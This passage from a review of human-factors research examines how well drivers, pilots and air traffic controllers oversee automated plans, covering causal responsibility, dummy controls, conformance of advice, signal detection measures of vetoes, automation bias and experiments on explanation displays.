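Suppose the car on the motorway can either leave at the next exit or stay on. Over many journeys it proposes each action half the time, and the driver can reverse any proposal. A driver who reverses one proposal in ten, equally often in either direction, still leaves the motorway half the time, so H(Z) = 1. An observer who knows the proposal can predict the outcome correctly 90 per cent of the time, which leaves an entropy of −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47. The driver's causal responsibility is therefore 0.47 ÷ 1 = 0.47. The same calculation gives the following values for other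 drivers, provided the car's information does not help to predict which proposals they reverse.

| Proposals the driver reverses | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 |

All four drivers have the same button and the same legal right to refuse, but they differ in how often they change the outcome in ways that the car's own information would not predict. Douer and Meyer find that this contribution is often low even when designers give the human major functions. They conclude that a policy of keeping a "human in the loop", which governments have promised for autonomous weapons, is a misleading guide to how much influence people have.

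The measure has an important limitation for judging a veto, because it captures the driver's influence over a typical run of journeys but does not show whether that influence is good or how much protection the driver offers in a rare emergency. A driver who reverses one proposal in ten at random scores 0.47 without making the journeys any better. A careful driver who would have stopped a bad plan may still score 0, because the car never makes a mistake and the driver never refuses anything. The measure also assumes that driver and car behave consistently over time, and it does not account for how long the driver has to respond.

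People's own ratings of their responsibility can differ greatly from this measure, as they did with Siebert's joystick. Seven of the 12 planned manoeuvres were lane changes and five were overtaking, so an observer without further information would be quite uncertain about which came next (an entropy of 0.98 bits). An observer who knew the car's script could predict each one perfectly, because every joystick movement led to the scripted manoeuvre. The students' causal responsibility for the kind of manoeuvre was therefore zero, yet they felt almost as responsible for a possible accident as when they steered the car themselves.

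The two are not directly comparable. This calculation leaves out the timing and the following distance, which students did control. The statement about accidents may also have made them think of blame, and people can accept blame for failing to supervise a car without believing they caused its manoeuvres. Drivers in George and colleagues' experiment felt responsible in both steering modes after being told that they had to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, so an instruction alone may do much to make people feel responsible.

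### Controls that do nothing

No driving experiment described here isolates the effect of a control that does nothing, such as a sham joystick. A designer might want to install one if it made people feel in control, since it would cost little, the passenger could not cause an accident with it, and it might keep people engaged. Some evidence from the other tasks described earlier suggests that it could work. Students who steered a dot felt more in control even when the computer ignored about half their key presses, although the dot did obey the rest. People who set meaningless priorities seemed to make more use of hiring advice, but that result was not significant after correction.

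The strongest objection to a dummy control is that it may lead people to blame someone who has no power. People whom a system cannot rely on, but who carry the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, are sometimes called "moral crumple zones", a term that Douer and Meyer also use. A dummy control would make this worse, because the operator would accept the blame too. After an accident, both a court and a driver who had pressed "accept" might believe that the driver had caused it.

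Dummy controls could also be dangerous in an emergency. Siebert and colleagues warn that drivers might reach for a joystick to avoid a collision if they believe it can do more than it does. This would delay their braking. In the supervised cars that UN Regulation No. 171 covers, a dummy brake or steering override would also violate the requirement that the driver can override the system at any time.

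Users may also discover the deception. Participants in these experiments had little time to find out that a control was false, and Siebert's team did not check whether any of them had noticed. An owner who uses a car every day will eventually press the wrong button and notice that the car still acts correctly. One of Avgousti's participants was "sometimes unsure if pressing a button would really change anything", even though the buttons in that study worked. A driver who discovers that one control is false has reason to doubt the others, including safety-critical ones.

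There is also less to gain from deception than it seems. Dietvorst's participants valued a small but real power to adjust the forecasts almost as much as a large one. If drivers respond in the same way, letting them postpone a lane change or choose a larger following distance within safe limits could provide much of the same reassurance without deceiving them.

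## What makes operators reject a plan that has been explained to them?

People who can actually refuse a machine's plan sometimes reject a sound one, even when the machine has told them about it. Researchers have studied this with air traffic controllers and with drivers in fog, and both groups seem to have compared the machine's plan with what they would have done themselves.

### Overtaking in fog

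A car with radar can overtake in fog that its driver can't see through. Woide, Stiegemeier and Baumann (2019), in *A Methodical Approach to Examine Conflicts in Context of Driver-Autonomous Vehicle-Interaction*, used fog to create situations where drivers would disagree with the automation's decisions. Their 29 participants travelled along a simulated country road at 100 km/h and repeatedly came up behind cars doing 60. The automation sometimes overtook and sometimes stayed behind. The researchers stressed beforehand that its sensors worked in fog, and asked participants to take over whenever they disagreed with its decision.

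Participants cancelled 2 per cent of the overtaking manoeuvres in clear weather, but 83 per cent when they could see only 50 m. When the car stayed behind the vehicle ahead, they cancelled that plan 95 per cent of the time in clear weather but accepted it in thick fog.

These choices fit people who rely on their own view of the road. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 m in 1.8 seconds, and an oncoming car at the same speed would halve that time, so nobody could overtake safely by eye. A general assurance that the radar worked did little to change how participants chose. They also had some reason to doubt this assurance, because one of the four overtaking manoeuvres in their practice drive had failed when the radar fell short and the car braked hard. Their questionnaire scores for acceptance of automated driving did not predict how often they cancelled.

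### A display that drivers could check

In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior in Automated Vehicles*, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested whether showing drivers what the radar detected would help. All 28 participants drove in fog with 50 m visibility. Half had a bird's-eye view of the road ahead and the vehicles on it. The other half had a display that only named the current manoeuvre, such as overtaking. Within each half, seven drivers met oncoming traffic and seven never did. The car overtook four times per driver, and drivers could abort by holding down the brake until they heard a tone.

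When there was oncoming traffic, a driver could see a vehicle on the display and then watch it come out of the fog when expected. When there was no oncoming traffic, the display showed an empty lane, which would have looked the same if the radar had missed a car.

Drivers who could check the display in this way rejected 18 per cent of the overtaking manoeuvres, or about five of 28. The other three groups rejected 68 per cent on average and did not differ significantly from one another. The simulated car always avoided accidents, so none of the rejected plans was faulty.

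Trust and conflict followed a similar pattern. Conflict here means how far drivers felt that their goals differed from the car's. Drivers with a display they could check reported more trust and less conflict than those whose display showed an empty lane. Drivers shown the empty lane also trusted the car less than drivers with no bird's-eye view, but Woide and colleagues report a test only for the overall pattern, not for this difference.

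Both groups with the bird's-eye view could confirm that it showed the car in front correctly. This did not reassure the drivers who saw no oncoming traffic, probably because the danger in overtaking comes from the other lane. An explanation may therefore have to show that the system has the ability its plan depends on, which here is detecting oncoming traffic.

Each group had only seven drivers, so one or two nervous people could have changed the result considerably. Woide and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in rejections, but their test statistic is about what one gets by treating all 112 manoeuvres as independent, even though each driver contributed four. Their other analysis allows for differences between drivers and gives a p-value of 0.040. In that analysis, the bird's-eye view left the odds of rejection unchanged without traffic and cut them to about a twentieth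 with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between these two effects runs from a 14 per cent reduction to a 420-fold reduction, so the benefit could be very small or very large.

Oncoming traffic let drivers check the display, but it also gave them more information than an empty lane would, and they may have been reassured simply by seeing the car take account of other vehicles. Traffic alone cannot explain the result, since it made no difference to drivers without the bird's-eye view. A better test would show all drivers the same traffic on the display and hide the real vehicles from half of them, for instance behind a barrier.

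Woide and colleagues argue that drivers without traffic did not ignore the display, because both groups looked at it for a similar time, but they had usable eye-tracking data from only eight people. Drivers also rated how much power they felt they had over the outcome. For three of the four manoeuvres, every rating the researchers analysed was 3 out of 5, possibly because they had discarded outlying answers. These ratings can't show whether the display affected the sense of control.

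### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

When two aircraft are on course to come too close, an air traffic controller often has more than one safe option, such as turning either aircraft left or right, by a little or a lot. Researchers use the term conformance for how closely a system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen.

The European project MUFASA tested the effect of conformance in an experiment that Westin (2017) describes in *Strategic Conformance*. Sixteen experienced controllers first solved the same conflict four times without knowing it was repeated. In a later simulation they met it again, with advice they believed came from automation. The advice was actually either a replay of the controller's own solution or a colleague's solution, which was different but also safe.

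Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. Safety alone can't explain the difference, because the colleague's solutions also worked. But the controllers still rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8 per cent), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the follow-up project.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to examine three possible reasons why people would reject their own work.

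The first was a dislike of advice from machines. Researchers gave five experienced controllers advice, attributing it sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The controllers also rated the supposed colleague's solutions as more similar to their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

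Another possibility was that controllers had not understood the advice. The trainees used two versions of a diagram showing which headings and speeds were safe. They found the reasons for a solution much easier to see with the richer version, but accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 replays of their own solutions and 12 of 18 of a colleague's. Westin and colleagues say this replicates the original finding, but a difference of two acceptances could easily be due to chance.

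The third reason, inconsistency, has the most support. Controllers mostly kept to a broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied in details such as the direction and size of the turn. A replay could match what a controller did weeks earlier and still differ from what they would do now. A controller who chooses a particular solution three times out of four, and accepts only what they would do at that moment, would reject its replay a quarter of the time. That is close to the observed rejection rate, though controllers clearly accept some solutions they would not have chosen.

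### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with advice from computer models and varied how much the display explained. The simulations with 34 controllers mentioned earlier belonged to this project. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two because of data errors. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

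- Personal advice followed patterns in the controller's own solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised advice came from an algorithm that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft safely apart with the smallest detour.

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a system that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The simplest display showed the proposed heading as a line. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The fullest also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

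Controllers could accept the advice, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change the advice to a climb or descent. Only the Swedish controllers could reject it outright and deal with the other aircraft instead. These options reveal partial disagreement that a yes-or-no choice would miss.

Every controller saw each combination of advice and display once in each of two traffic situations. The table shows which advice they agreed with most.

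| Simulation | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, situation A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, situation B | No significant overall difference | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, situation A | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, situation B | Personal and group | Optimised |

The project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, states that personalisation affected controllers' responses, "but not in a uniform direction". One reason is that the labels describe the advice poorly. Most controllers had varied their solutions, and the researchers had too few from each to train a personal model, so they built the personal advice from whatever patterns they could find. In situation A in Italy, controllers who saw only the line rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was.

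The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy, it was an early, slight turn that left about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it came more than a minute later and left over 10 nautical miles.

The results are more consistent when analysed by the controllers' own ratings of similarity instead of the labels. In all three cases where agreement differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they rated most like their own solution. However, they rated agreement and similarity in the same pause, so one rating may have influenced the other.

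### How an explanation can lower acceptance

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no significant main effect of the display, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction. They suggest that the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to compare the advice with their own preferences. A controller who likes to leave 7 miles can see the disagreement at once if the display shows that the system is aiming for 10.5, but would have to work it out if the display showed only a line.

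The researchers compared controllers whose usual separation distance was close to the target of the optimised advice with those whose usual distance was further from it. In situation B in Italy, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the first group left the planned distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the second changed it by 2.6 miles. In situation B in Sweden, the figures were 1.1 and 3.2 miles. An explanation could therefore appeal to one group and put off the other with little change in the average.

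This is plausible but far from settled. The groups contained only seven or nine controllers. If the researchers tested all seven of their measures for each display in each situation, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. They report 11 significant differences, six of them with the fullest explanation. One of the other five was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In situation A in Italy, when they saw only the line, the controllers with the more distant preference agreed more with the optimised advice.

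Pilots also compare recommendations with their own plans. This may be why fewer of them accepted everything NASA's diversion planner proposed for high-risk aircraft when it gave reasons. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports that some German airline pilots already had a decision in mind and took a matching recommendation as confirmation. A few deliberately ignored the recommendation until they had decided for themselves.

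If people work this way, an explanation matters mainly when the machine's plan differs from theirs, and it can then change their minds only if they can judge whether it is true. The drivers in fog doubted that the opposite lane was clear, but they had a reason to believe the display once they saw that it was right about other vehicles. The controllers could easily check the planned distance, but for some of them the explanation confirmed that the system's aim differed from theirs and did not show them why 10.5 miles was better than 7.

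According to CORDIS, lower acceptance is not a failure if the algorithm is poor. In air traffic control, this is hard to judge because several distances between aircraft are safe, so whether an algorithm is poor depends partly on the controller's taste.

### When rejecting a suggestion is reasonable

A driver who can't check a suggestion may still know how often the system is right. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled how such a driver should decide. They asked 315 people to rate the outcomes of driving decisions from −10 to 10. In one case, the car reaches a junction and suggests either giving way to a possible oncoming vehicle or going ahead. The average ratings were as follows, assuming that the system was always right about the other vehicle:

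| Driver's decision | A vehicle is coming | No vehicle is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Go ahead | −3.96 | 2.77 |

If the system is right with probability p, the expected value of a decision is

p × (value if the system is right) + (1 − p) × (value if the system is wrong).

Suppose the car suggests going ahead and is right 60 per cent of the time. Following the suggestion is worth 0.6 × 2.77 + 0.4 × (−3.96) = 0.08, while giving way is worth 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 5.57 = 2.38, so the driver should reject the suggestion. At 90 per cent accuracy, the values are 2.10 and 0.78, so the driver should follow it. The two choices are equally good at about 79 per cent accuracy. If the car instead suggests giving way, the driver should follow the suggestion whenever the car's accuracy is above about 21 per cent.

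A driver can therefore reasonably refuse one suggestion and follow another from the same system, because the mistakes have different consequences. Overtaking in fog resembles going ahead at the junction, since wrongly going ahead could be fatal and a needless refusal causes a short delay. On this view, a display that drivers can check reduces rejections by raising their estimate of p.

Zhang and colleagues then had 54 people make such decisions in a simulator after hearing that the system was 60, 90 or 99 per cent accurate. People followed the suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher. They had no time limit and took 3.5 seconds on average. The expected value of their choices was about 15 per cent below the best possible.

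Another 54 people worked under time limits with a system that was 90 per cent accurate. Their choices fell 24 per cent short of the best with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38 per cent with 1.5 seconds and 49 per cent with half a second. At half a second, they followed the suggestions more often in the junction task, but more often picked the cautious option when the suggestion concerned overtaking or choosing a route. Under management by exception with a very short time limit, a rejection may therefore reflect general caution more than judgement of the plan.

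The experiments tested only one kind of explanation, the system's overall accuracy. Participants responded by pressing keys, never saw the results of their decisions and had nothing to lose. The calculation of the best choice also used average ratings from the earlier survey, so a participant who feared collisions more than average could look irrational while following their own priorities.

### The trouble with a system that always agrees

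The easiest way to avoid rejection is to propose what the operator would have done anyway. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude from MAHALO that advice was most beneficial when it closely matched the controller's preferences and came with little explanation. Their further claim that explanations are unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing is too strong, because the experiment was too small to show that explanations had no effect, and "the right thing" here mostly meant what the controller already preferred.

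Advice that matches what the operator would have chosen can save effort, but it adds little to their judgement. Suppose a controller and a system would choose the same solution in 80 of 100 conflicts, and in the other 20 the system's solution is better 15 times and worse five times. A controller who accepts only matching advice gains none of the 15 improvements, and a system that copied the controller perfectly would never offer them. A controller who accepts everything gains all 15 but also takes on the five worse solutions. An explanation is most useful if it helps the controller tell the better solutions from the worse ones.

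A system that copies an operator can also reproduce the operator's mistakes. Westin warns in his thesis that conformance can lead operators to accept and trust a system regardless of how well it performs.

The follow-up study to MUFASA suggests starting with advice that closely matches the controller's own solutions, then moving gradually towards better ones as trust grows. None of the experiments described here tested this approach. Its weakness is that controllers who trust a system because it agrees with them have learned very little about whether to trust its advice when they disagree.

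Cocchioni and colleagues propose, more modestly, that the system look for the best solution, adapt to the operator where several answers are equally good, and explain its choice when it departs from the operator's preference. Separation distance is a good candidate for such adaptation because controllers differ in how much they like to leave beyond the safe minimum. Letting controllers set this extra distance would also give them the kind of limited adjustment that Dietvorst's participants valued.

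The best time to give advice is harder to settle. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they did not match the controllers' own strategy, and recommend giving advice before the operator has decided. This would probably reduce rejections and spare the operator the work of comparing two plans. But early advice can steer people towards one kind of solution. For example, MAHALO's system always turned a single aircraft, while some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. An operator who sees the machine's plan first may also never form their own plan to compare it with, which is presumably why some of the German pilots chose to look at the recommendation last.

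## Do operators who can refuse a plan stop the bad ones?

In the experiments on rejection, nearly all the plans that controllers and drivers refused were safe, so their refusals reflected caution or taste more than good oversight. To find out whether a veto protects anyone, researchers have to include some wrong plans and count how many wrong plans and how many sound ones operators refuse.

### Measuring oversight with signal detection

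Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, gives a way to separate an operator's skill at spotting faults from a general readiness to say no. It starts from two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty plans that the operator rejects.
- The false-rejection rate, F, is the share of sound plans that the operator rejects.

The theory supposes that every plan looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Faulty plans look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the operator rejects any plan that looks more suspicious than a certain limit. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average faulty plan and the average sound one, in standard deviations:

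d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.4) = −0.25 and z(0.1) = −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the operator cannot tell faulty plans from sound ones at all. The criterion, c, shows where the operator's limit lies in relation to the midpoint between the two groups:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means that the operator leans towards accepting plans, and a negative c means that they lean towards rejecting them.

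Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are faulty, and an operator who gets no explanation rejects 20 of the faulty plans and 95 of the 950 sound ones. The operator's hit rate is H = 0.40, the false-alarm rate is F = 0.10, and sensitivity is d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. The table compares this operator with one who gets a merely persuasive explanation and one who gets an explanation that exposes faults.

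| Explanation | Faulty plans rejected (of 50) | Sound plans rejected (of 950) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 95 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Persuasive | 12 | 38 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Exposes faults | 35 | 95 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The persuasive explanation makes the operator refuse less of everything. It leaves d′ almost unchanged and raises c, so the operator is no better at recognising faults and simply uses the veto less. The explanation that exposes faults lets the operator catch 15 more of them without refusing any more sound plans. (It also lowers c, because the midpoint from which c is measured has moved.)

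The percentage of correct decisions is a poor way to rank these explanations. The operator decides correctly in 87.5 per cent of cases without an explanation, 89.0 per cent with the explanation that exposes faults and 92.4 per cent with the persuasive one. Someone who approved all 1,000 plans without looking would be correct in 95 per cent of cases.

### When a veto pays

Whether a veto is worth having depends on how much is lost through each kind of mistake. Suppose refusing a sound plan loses one unit, perhaps through a short delay, and letting a faulty plan through loses three, five or ten. Stopping a faulty plan loses nothing, assuming the operator has a better alternative. The total loss across the 1,000 plans is then as follows.

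| Arrangement | Fault costs 3 | Fault costs 5 | Fault costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| Veto, no explanation | 185 | 245 | 395 |
| Veto, persuasive explanation | 152 | 228 | 418 |
| Veto, explanation that exposes faults | 140 | 170 | 245 |

When a missed fault does three times as much harm as a needless refusal, the operator without an explanation does more harm than good, because 95 needless refusals outweigh 20 faults caught. The veto does more good than harm only when a missed fault is more than 4.75 times as harmful as a needless refusal (95 ÷ 20).

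The persuasive explanation prevents 57 needless refusals but lets eight more faults through, so it is an improvement only if a fault does less than about seven times as much harm as a needless refusal (57 ÷ 8). Many faults in aviation and on the railways surely do far more harm than that. If the ratio exceeds about 28, however, refusing every plan does less harm than relying on the operator without an explanation, and the machine should not be making such plans at all.

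### Pilots who approved faulty plans

Management by consent should give the operator the best chance of stopping a fault, because the machine waits for approval. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

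Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they did not refuse or interrupt what the automation proposed. They were particularly bad at noticing faults in how the automation carried out an instruction, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected. The flight computers described earlier do this when they delete altitude restrictions after the crew selects another runway.

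Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. If they are right, a useful explanation would list every change that approval will cause, including any the pilot did not request. A message that confirmed only the requested change would strengthen the false impression that nothing else had happened.

Because every descent contained a conflict, the experiment measured missed faults but not needless refusals, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. Faults are also much rarer in ordinary flying, and pilots who rarely meet one probably look less carefully, so the experiment may overestimate the share of faults they would catch.

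### Too early or too late

Under management by exception, the operator has to decide both whether and when to step in. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in a proposed form of air traffic control. Aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their distance from each other, and controllers would take over only when something went wrong.

Dekker and Woods gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a drawing of a future radar screen and gave them the rules of the proposed system. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft, which had just reported starting to climb, lost its radio. Its altitude reporting then failed too, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

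One controller suggested taking command of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Taking over only the leading aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed, which they thought could make things worse. If every pilot announced each manoeuvre in advance, the controller would get too many messages to handle. A general warning would be of little use, because the controllers could not say what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, one of them asked whether they had to do anything.

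Dekker and Woods call the choice of when to intervene a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that intervention is necessary and must restrict many aircraft because it is unclear which ones are in danger. Waiting provides better evidence but leaves less time to act on it. In signal detection terms, waiting raises the hit rate but lowers the value of each hit. Suppose an operator who decides early recognises 20 of 50 faults and has time to prevent harm from all 20. By waiting, the same operator might recognise 40 but have time to prevent harm from only 16.

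An alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold does not remove the dilemma, because the designer has to choose the threshold and may make the alarm sound too early or too late. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously reports how hard it is working to keep things under control, so that the supervisor can ask about a growing difficulty before it becomes an emergency. Such reports differ from the explanations in most experiments, which describe why the machine chose a plan.

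Experience may help less than expected. When a controller intervenes early, nobody finds out whether the aircraft would have resolved the problem without help. According to Dekker and Woods, controllers may therefore drift back towards waiting, until a close call frightens them into intervening early again.

The study was exploratory. Its participants worked from still pictures without a time limit, and Dekker and Woods did not test the continuous reports they recommend. The argument that training cannot remove the dilemma rests more on persuasive reasoning about evidence and time than on what six people said in one session.

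### Automation bias

People can also miss a fault when they have the time and information to find it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and ignore, or not look for, information that contradicts it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

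An operator who rarely rejects a machine's plans is not necessarily biased. If 95 per cent of the plans are sound and faults do little harm, approving nearly all of them may be best. To show automation bias, researchers need wrong advice and some evidence that people could have decided correctly. They can get this evidence by ensuring that the fault is visible or by recording what each person would have decided alone.

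### Reasons that helped people catch mistakes

In an experiment with a simulated military convoy, giving people reasons clearly helped them to reject bad suggestions. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people supervise three vehicles while watching camera images for hostile figures. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and six were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from messages in which a commander confirmed or ruled out activity in the area. RoboLeader needed their approval to change the route (management by consent), and the simulation paused while they decided.

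Participants who saw only the suggestions accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones, compared with 1.14 for those who also saw the reason for each suggestion. Participants who knew which hazard had prompted a change could presumably compare that hazard with the commander's latest message.

A further group saw the same reasons with a note of how old the information was, such as one hour or six, similar to the remark "closure report is forty minutes old" in the motorway example. This group accepted an average of 2.65 of the wrong suggestions, significantly more than the group that saw reasons alone. Wright and colleagues think participants could not tell what the age of a report meant for their decision, and that such ambiguity encourages people to go along with the machine. The group with the note also rejected slightly fewer of the sound suggestions, although that difference was not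 significant.

The group that caught the most mistakes reported the least trust. On a scale from 12 to 84, participants who saw reasons alone scored 54.4, compared with 58.6 for those who saw only suggestions and 61.6 for those who saw both reasons and the age of the information. Only the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was significant. A designer who measured only trust would have chosen the display with both reasons and age, which let through more than twice as many mistakes as the display with reasons alone.

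Reasons helped more when participants had less other information. In the experiment just described, the map showed hazards on the current route but not on the proposed one. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) reports a second experiment in which the map showed hazards on both routes. Participants then rejected more suggestions with every display, and reasons had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted. Showing the age of the information again seemed to make participants less careful.

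### Reasons that only helped people accept good advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found a different benefit in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel, the risk of discovery and conditions such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. Students had 25 seconds to agree or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they were right.

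The display always showed how much importance the aid gave to each factor, and for half the missions it also showed the aid's calculations as bar graphs. When the aid had overlooked something, such as rain on the route, the symbol for it was missing from the graph, so an attentive student could see the mistake.

The graphs reduced how often students rejected good advice from 14 to 9 per cent, but hardly changed how often they rejected bad advice (72 per cent with the simple display, 73 per cent with the graphs). With the graphs, students also decided about a second faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid slightly more.

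The d′ values in the table come from each group's average rates, so that the two experiments are comparable. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated d′ for each student before averaging, which gives somewhat higher values (1.81 and 2.15).

| Experiment and display | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy, suggestion only | 46% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Convoy, reasons | 81% | 9% | 2.2 |
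| Convoy, reasons and age of information | 56% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Uninhabited vehicles, simple display | 72% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Uninhabited vehicles, calculations shown | 73% | 9% | 2.0 |

Giving reasons raised operators' sensitivity (d′) in both experiments, but only the convoy operators stopped more mistakes, so a higher d′ does not guarantee more protection. The students working with uninhabited vehicles became better at telling good advice from bad but also readier to agree, so they rejected about as much bad advice as before. They did refuse less good advice, which is a real gain if needless refusals do serious harm, but the graphs did almost nothing to help them stop faulty plans.

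One likely reason for the difference is that the students could see all the facts about the vehicles and the weather without the graphs. In the experiment where reasons helped, the convoy's operators had less information, because their map showed no hazards on the proposed route. When Wright gave operators fuller maps, reasons stopped helping them too.

The effect of explanations may also depend on how reliable people expect the aid to be. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told people in advance how reliable it would be. Fuller explanations helped people reject bad advice when they expected an unreliable aid but not when they expected a reliable one, perhaps because they then stopped examining the explanation closely. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice and less able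 overall to tell good advice from bad.

### Explaining the aid before the task

An operator can also learn how a machine works before using it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied this with 72 students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. The students learned that, under the rules of the sea, a ship in their position should turn right and pass behind the other ship. But sometimes a left turn was safer, and the decision aid recommended it. The instructions told them that the aid considered safety and efficiency as well as the rules.

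In an earlier version of the experiment, students followed only 48 per cent of the recommendations to turn left. In this version, they followed 61 per cent of the correct ones. Students probably found the advice easier to accept because they knew that the aid had accounted for the rule and that there was good reason to depart from it. Performance also improved, because following correct advice left almost twice as much room between the ships as rejecting it.

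Pharmer and colleagues did not randomly assign students to the old and new instructions. They had also changed the aid, which had previously ignored the rules. The new instructions, the changed aid, or a difference between the two groups of students could explain the result.

The students were also poor at supervising the aid. They rejected 32 per cent of its wrong turns and 28 per cent of its correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. Safety improved because they agreed more often with an aid that was right in seven out of eight turns. They could barely tell good advice from bad, so they would have done better to follow it every time. However, each student received only four wrong recommendations, so the 32 per cent is a rough estimate.

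### Confidence displays

Showing operators how likely an aid is to be wrong could help them reject bad advice. In the uninhabited-vehicle experiment, about half the students saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had been told meant 60 or 90 per cent. The labels were accurate. These students rejected 74 per cent of the bad advice when confidence was lower and 64 per cent when it was higher. But they also rejected more of the good advice when confidence was lower, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, did not change significantly. Overall, they did no better than students who never saw the labels.

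The students seem to have used the label to decide how suspicious to be, rather than how closely to examine the graphs. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the graphs to be most useful when the aid indicated uncertainty, but found no such effect.

Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit either. In their second experiment, 56 students used the ship's aid, which was now wrong on about a quarter of turns, and half of them saw its confidence as a percentage. Those who saw the percentage followed 60.6 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while the others followed 51.3 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result is no evidence that the display helped people catch mistakes.

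The display may have failed because the confidence it showed varied much less than the aid's accuracy. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right but reported 75 to 80 per cent confidence. On the hardest, it was right only 59 per cent of the time but reported 65 to 69 per cent. A student would have had to notice that confidence had dropped by about ten points and guess that accuracy had dropped by 41.

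Confidence displays have worked better for some experts. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they saw the system's current confidence instead of its overall reliability. But many pilots rejected advice whenever confidence was low, including advice that was correct.

### The 2026 studies of decision support

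Two experiments published in 2026 tested more directly whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs. Both used a chart of how much each factor contributed to the result, a kind of explanation now common with AI systems. Neither involved an operator or a moving machine.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a post. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how factors such as grades and language skills had affected the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too, and might show that an applicant's final grade had strongly lowered the score even though the CV listed an excellent grade.

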